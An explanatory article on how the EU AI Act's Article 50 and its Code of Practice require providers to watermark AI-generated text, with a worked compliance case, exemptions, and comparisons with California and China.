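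The two duties are also independent. A newspaper can publish a wholly machine-written article without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it, but the provider of the writing tool should still have marked the text. The European Commission does not count a superficial grammar check or a check by another AI system as review. When a label is required, it belongs near the headline, at the top of the text or in the colophon, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The publisher adds this label after generation, so decoding settings can't affect it.

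Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output. Deployers got no extra time. Nobody has to mark older output retroactively, but a deployer who now publishes old text must label it if the disclosure duty applies.

The maximum fine for breaching the marking duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million. National authorities enforce the duty unless the same company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, in which case the EU's AI Office does. A company that serves someone else's open-weight model therefore normally answers to a national authority, to which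 anyone can complain.

### What counts as good enough

The European Commission explains each of the four requirements in its guidelines, which are not legally binding. The last column of the table lists a difficulty that each requirement poses for text watermarks.

| Requirement | What the marking and detection must do | Difficulty for text |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Find the provider's marks and let people recognise its AI content | A mark is no help to people who can't get it checked |
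| Reliable | Tell the system's output from other content in normal conditions | Short and predictable texts carry little signal |
| Robust | Keep working after common changes and deliberate attacks | Changing a quarter of the words cut textGrain's detection rate to 17% |
| Interoperable | Work across different providers' systems | Each provider has its own secret key |

No current text watermark fully meets all four requirements, so a provider's duty depends heavily on what counts as "technically feasible". The Commission treats feasibility as an objective question. A provider can't plead that it lacks engineers if a suitable method is on the market, but it doesn't have to use one that is still experimental. The authorities can consider cost, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that cost alone does not exempt a provider, and that how strictly the rules are applied at first will depend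 on each authority.

This standard favours sampling watermarks over weight watermarks. vLLM includes a ready-made sampling watermark, so a provider would find it hard to argue that sampling watermarks are infeasible. Weight watermarks are still mostly research projects, and an authority would find it hard to insist on them.

### Text that needs no mark

Several kinds of text fall outside the marking duty, according to the European Commission:

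- Corrections of grammar and spelling, minor polishing and translations. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning.
- Very short output, such as single words and image captions.
- Source code, including the comments that belong to it.
- Messages between machines that no person reads, and intermediate steps such as a model's reasoning.
- Strictly technical output that stays within a limited group of professionals, with safeguards to keep it there.
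- Output of systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

These exemptions cover much of the text that is hardest to watermark, such as JSON tool calls and short programs. They do not cover worked mathematics solutions that students read, because these are ordinary output of the system, yet detectors miss most such solutions even at 2,000 tokens.

Text that is exempt from the duty to mark may still be marked. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, points out that Claude's watermark also covers grammar corrections. A positive test therefore doesn't show that the law required anyone to mark the text.

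### What the Code of Practice asks for text

Providers can choose how to meet the duty, but the EU recognises one way in particular, the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The Code turns the legal requirements into specific measures. According to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by the law firm Morais Leitão, the European Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the board of member states' representatives agreed the next day.

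Signing the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't guarantee it. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers have to show that their own methods are good enough, and the European Commission suggests they compare those methods with the Code's measures and explain the gaps.

The Code normally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Earlier drafts allowed a provenance certificate instead of a text watermark, but the final version dropped it, as PPC Land reports. A provider may also log its output, but Bontcheva and colleagues do not accept logging alone.

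The watermark requirement starts at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Bontcheva has said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers. PPC Land reports that the drafters expect to lower the 200-token threshold as methods improve.

The duty begins at the threshold length, but detection at that length is far from certain. textGrain missed about a fifth of 200-token texts in OpenAI's own test, and low temperatures make detection harder. A provider can therefore follow the Code and still produce many texts that its own detector misses.

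There is no agreed benchmark for how many misses are too many. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, considers this one of the main unresolved problems. Until there is a benchmark, providers can rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities may review. Because providers choose these tests, an authority should ask for results on the product's real settings and tasks.

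### How the Code treats open-weight models

The Code's December 2025 draft suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, argued that the second draft's requirements for open-weight models still needed strengthening. But the final version, by Bontcheva and colleagues, only encourages model developers to provide watermarking, so that companies building on their models can comply more easily.

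A developer could follow even this encouragement without a weight watermark, because the Code uses "model watermarking" for a mark that the system adds during inference. The developer could release a well-tested sampling watermark and a detector along with the model. That would help companies that want to comply, but it wouldn't stop a company from loading the same weights into other software.

The retreat from a binding rule was reasonable given what weight watermarks can do today. The rule would have required developers to accept some loss of quality for a mark that fine-tuning often erases. But without the rule, downloaded weights are unlikely to carry a mark.

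The European Commission (2026) counted 103 signatories to the provider section on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used open-weight models, or Hugging Face, the main site for downloading such models. Signing is voluntary, so their absence breaks no law. A company can also mark text without signing, as SpaceXSI does by default in its API.

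### A worked case: the watermark is off

Suppose a company in Lyon downloads an open-weight model, runs it with vLLM and offers the public a writing assistant under its own brand. It has left the watermark off and uses no other mark. Applying the European Commission's guidelines to everyone involved gives these results:

| Party | Position under Article 50 | In breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that published only the weights | Supplies a model, which is outside Article 50 | No |
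| Makers of vLLM | Supply a software component | No |
| The company in Lyon | Provider of the writing assistant | Yes, unless all its output is exempt |
| Customer that publishes an article on a public issue | Deployer | Only if it owes readers a disclosure and gives none |
| Student who uses the assistant for homework | Personal use | No |
| Website that hosts a customer's article | Only distributes the text | No |

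Article 50 doesn't prescribe a sampling watermark, so the breach is the company's failure to mark its output. The company could use another method, such as having a second model paraphrase each answer with watermarking turned on. It would then have to show that this method meets the four requirements, and to provide a way to detect the mark.

The open licence does not exempt the company from Article 50, which also applies to open-source AI systems. The exemption for components covers only those who supply a model or tool that isn't itself a system. The company also could not easily argue that marking is infeasible, because its own software has a built-in watermark.

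The company might have turned the watermark off because it compares ten answers to each question and needs them to vary. The answers users never see are arguably intermediate steps that need no mark, but the answer a user reads is final output. The company could use a watermark designed to keep answers independent, or add one when it writes up the chosen answer.

Changing the facts can change who is responsible:

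- **The developer also runs a chatbot.** It is then the provider of that chatbot and has to mark its output, even though it has no such duty for the downloadable weights.
- **The assistant is only for employees.** A company that builds a system for its own use is still a provider. The exemption for internal technical output wouldn't cover press releases that staff write with the assistant.
- **Customers can switch the mark off.** The company remains responsible for the system's output, whoever uses it. It should therefore remove vLLM's switch from customers' requests or limit it to exempt tasks.
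- **The company buys marked text from an API and has a small model shorten it.** It can rely on another firm's watermark only as long as that watermark is still in the answers its own users receive.
- **A cloud firm serves the model through a bare API.** If customers can use the service as it stands, the cloud firm is probably a provider. If they have to build a system around it, the firm looks more like a supplier of a component. A contract can settle who does the marking, but the company whose name is on the finished system remains responsible for it.
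- **A student runs the model on a laptop.** The weights' developer has no marking duty, and the student's personal use is outside the deployer's duties. It is hard to identify anyone who would have to mark the homework.

An authority could easily check the company in Lyon. It could open an account, generate twenty long answers and submit them to the company's detector. If the answers were marked, even a detector that recognised only 20% of marked answers would miss all twenty about 1% of the time. Having no detector would itself be a breach. No such test exists for the student's laptop, because the authority would first have to know about the laptop.

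### Rules in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025 by AB 853, covers images, audio and video but not text. China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect in September 2025, also cover text but rely mainly on visible labels. The table compares both, as enacted in 2025, with the EU's rules. Anyone subject to them should check for later changes.

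| | EU, Article 50 | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 for AI providers, 2027 for platforms and model hosts | 1 September 2025 |
| AI providers covered | Any size | More than a million monthly users | Services offered to the public |
| Text | Machine-readable marks, and reader disclosure for some published text | Not covered | Visible labels for services such as chatbots, and metadata in files |
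| Licensees | A company offering a system under its own name has the provider's duties | Must keep the system's ability to add hidden disclosures | A company offering a service to the public has its own duties |
| Platforms that distribute content | Encouraged to preserve marks | Large ones must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Must check for metadata and label content |
| Sites that host model weights | No duty under Article 50 | Must not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures | No specific duty |
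| Open weights | Outside the marking duty unless part of a system | Covered if the developer is large enough | Duties begin when someone offers a service |

The Californian Act would not require the company in Lyon to mark its text, even if the company had millions of users in the state. China would require it to show users a visible label, whether or not the text carried a watermark.

California's rules for licensees are a poor fit for open weights. A covered provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed the system's ability to add hidden disclosures. Revocation is effective when the provider can close the licensee's account, but it can't delete downloaded weights, and common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 describe their grant of rights as irrevocable.

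China's approach hardly depends on the decoding loop. A service can add a visible notice to any text, however it chose the words, and regulators encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. However, a reader can easily delete the notice. The Measures also let a service supply content without a visible label when a user asks, provided it explains the user's own labelling duties and keeps records for at least six months. This makes ordinary uses easier, but enforcement then depends on what the user does with the content.

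### Who may use the detectors

EU law requires more than marking text. The European Commission expects every mark to come with a way for people who might see the content to detect it. Bontcheva and colleagues let providers supply this as a public specification, a program or an online service. It must be free, but providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the detector is expensive to run.

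For free-form text, a provider may limit its watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, because short or edited texts can give misleading results. These experts include regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and universities. The restriction is meant to end when more reliable methods become standard.

There are good reasons to restrict access to a detector. Anyone with unlimited access could keep changing a text until it passed, and frightened or angry people could easily misread a weak result. But the restriction can put a student at a disadvantage, because the university may be able to test an essay when the student can't. Universities that use a restricted detector should at least give the student the full result, including the false positive rate, and allow an independent second test.

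Under the Code, a user of the detector can ask for a digitally signed result that contains a hash of the text, the time and the detector's identity. The student can then confirm which text the university tested and that the result is genuine. The signature can't show that the detector worked correctly or that the provider chose a sensible threshold. The detector must also delete the submitted text immediately, so anyone who may need a second test has to keep an exact copy.

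With fully verifiable detection, anyone could repeat the test. The European Commission would ideally like standard detectors that run on a user's own device, but this is difficult with today's watermarks because such a detector usually reveals the secret key. TextSeal2 allows a compromise in which one of two keys is published, but the public test misses more marked texts.

With open-weight models, thousands of companies could each have their own key and, as with Mistral's keyrings, every extra key adds a chance of a false match. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1% across 100 detectors, each detector would need a rate of about 0.01%, and would then miss more marked texts.

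Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the options:

- A standard interface can pass a query to the right detector.
- A public "signpost" in the content can indicate which detector to use.
- A group of signatories can run a shared detector.
- A provider can use another method that works as well.

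A standard interface makes the detectors easier to reach, but if it tries all of them, the false matches still add up. A signpost to the right detector would reduce the number of tests, but in plain text it would also need to survive copying and editing. For small companies that run open-weight models, a shared detector looks most practical. They could register their keys with it instead of each running a public service, and its operator could correct for the number of keys.

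Such a registry could also help when companies close. Under the Code, a provider that stops offering its detector without a replacement must give the detector to the authorities so they can still check older text. A small company that switches off its server may forget to do this, but a shared registry would still have the key.

### Why the incentives don't line up

People who argue that voluntary marking will fail usually start with who pays for it. The provider pays to develop the mark, run the detector and answer complaints, but much of the benefit goes to teachers, readers and rival companies that want to keep AI text out of their training data. Some paying customers would rather have no mark. If one provider marks its text and another doesn't, the customers who most want to hide their use of AI have a reason to switch.

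Platforms and publishers have mixed motives too. Uuk reports that the researcher Walter Pasquarelli points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know a machine generated the content. A platform that earns money from engagement therefore has reason to label less than its readers would like. Users can also have mixed motives, since a reader may want every article labelled but not want a label on an email that a chatbot helped them write.

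Developers of inference software answer to the people who run models, who notice slow generation, repetitive answers and broken output formats but have no reason to notice whether a stranger can identify the text's origin.

Some evidence goes against this argument. Anthropic marks text worldwide, although EU law doesn't require that, and more than a hundred organisations have signed the provider section of the Code. Providers also benefit from being able to recognise their own output, and some business customers want marked text. But most of the large companies began marking text only shortly before the EU rules took effect, or afterwards. The law seems to be a major reason they did so, and it works best on companies with a brand and a European business to protect.

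Google signed the Code but warned that overlapping labels and disclosures could make it harder for people to get clear context, according to PPC Land. This is a legitimate complaint about badly designed rules, because readers would learn very little from a label that appears on nearly everything. It is a reason to use visible labels only where they help, but a weaker objection to an invisible mark that people check only when they have a question.

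### Defaults and licence terms

Inference software could turn watermarking on by default whenever someone uses it to serve the public. At best, this would cover the many companies that never consider whether to watermark. A company that wanted to serve unmarked text would have to turn watermarking off, and an authority could ask why. In the Lyon case, the default would have prevented a breach caused by inattention.

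The burden depends on the design. A good default would keep repeated answers varied, which vLLM's current default doesn't do. It would also skip exempt output such as code and let operators turn it off for research. Each installation needs a new secret key and an easy way to register that key.

A deployer who refuses the default can turn it off by changing one setting. If the developers removed that setting, the deployer could edit the code or use another program. A default therefore won't stop a determined fraudster, but it is still worth having for everyone else, and it is probably the easiest improvement available for open models.

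Licence terms would give a model's developer a contractual claim against anyone who removed the marks. This could work between two known companies, especially if the licensee depends on the developer for updates or support. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to prohibit tampering with metadata marks in their terms or documentation, but accept a notice of good practice for free and open-source licences. The measure doesn't mention switching off a text watermark.

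A stricter licence would burden legitimate users, since a researcher might need permission just to compare sampling methods. Many people would also stop considering the model open source, because the licence would restrict how they could change it. The licence would also be hard to enforce, because a licensee who breaks the term produces text without the mark linking it to the model, so the developer may never find out. Licence terms work best for large commercial customers, who can also agree to audits.

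### Duties on model hosts and limits on APIs

A few websites distribute most open-weight models, so lawmakers could require these sites to refuse models without a mark, as California plans to do for images, audio and video. An authority would then have to supervise a few hosts instead of thousands of deployers. Hosts could also show whether a model has a text watermark and where to find the detector, which would help companies that want to comply.

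A ban would work badly for text. A sampling watermark isn't in the weights, so a host can't find it in an uploaded file. To check for a watermark that is in the weights, the host would have to generate many texts with the model and set a minimum detection rate. Honest researchers could fail this test by fine-tuning a marked model, so the host would have to either reject useful models or accept marks that hardly work.

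Deployers could avoid the ban by using a foreign host, sharing files directly or keeping a copy they already have. Requiring hosts to publish clear information about marking would cost much less and give compliant companies most of the same benefit.

Providers of closed models could instead limit the settings their APIs offer. Ruling out low temperatures could keep the watermark stronger, and blocking custom token bans could let providers test the remaining settings more thoroughly.

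Broad limits on settings would take away options that customers use for good reasons, such as low temperatures and word bans. The customers most determined to avoid a watermark could move to an open-weight model or reword the output, so the limits would mostly affect customers who are willing to cooperate. Providers could instead keep the useful settings, publish how each affects detection, and prevent only accidental removal of the watermark.

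### Leaving some open models unmarked

The remaining choice is to accept that some text from open models will carry no mark. This preserves private use, research and the freedom to change software. It also avoids telling the public that a negative test means a person wrote the text. But people who need to know where a text came from have to rely on weaker evidence, such as post hoc detectors, or ask the writer for drafts, and anyone who wants to avoid marking can do so completely.

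The EU has already accepted this for downloaded weights that people use privately, but not for companies that offer those models to the public. There are practical reasons to keep that distinction, because such a company can be identified, controls the decoding loop and produces text that an authority can test.

The gap could become harder to tolerate if an open-weight model made large-scale deception much easier. The European Commission says that marking at the model level may, where appropriate, be one of the ways developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk reduce that risk. A regulator could use this to ask more of the developers of a few powerful models without imposing the same duty on every small release. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, even an order that the developer obeys can change only later versions.
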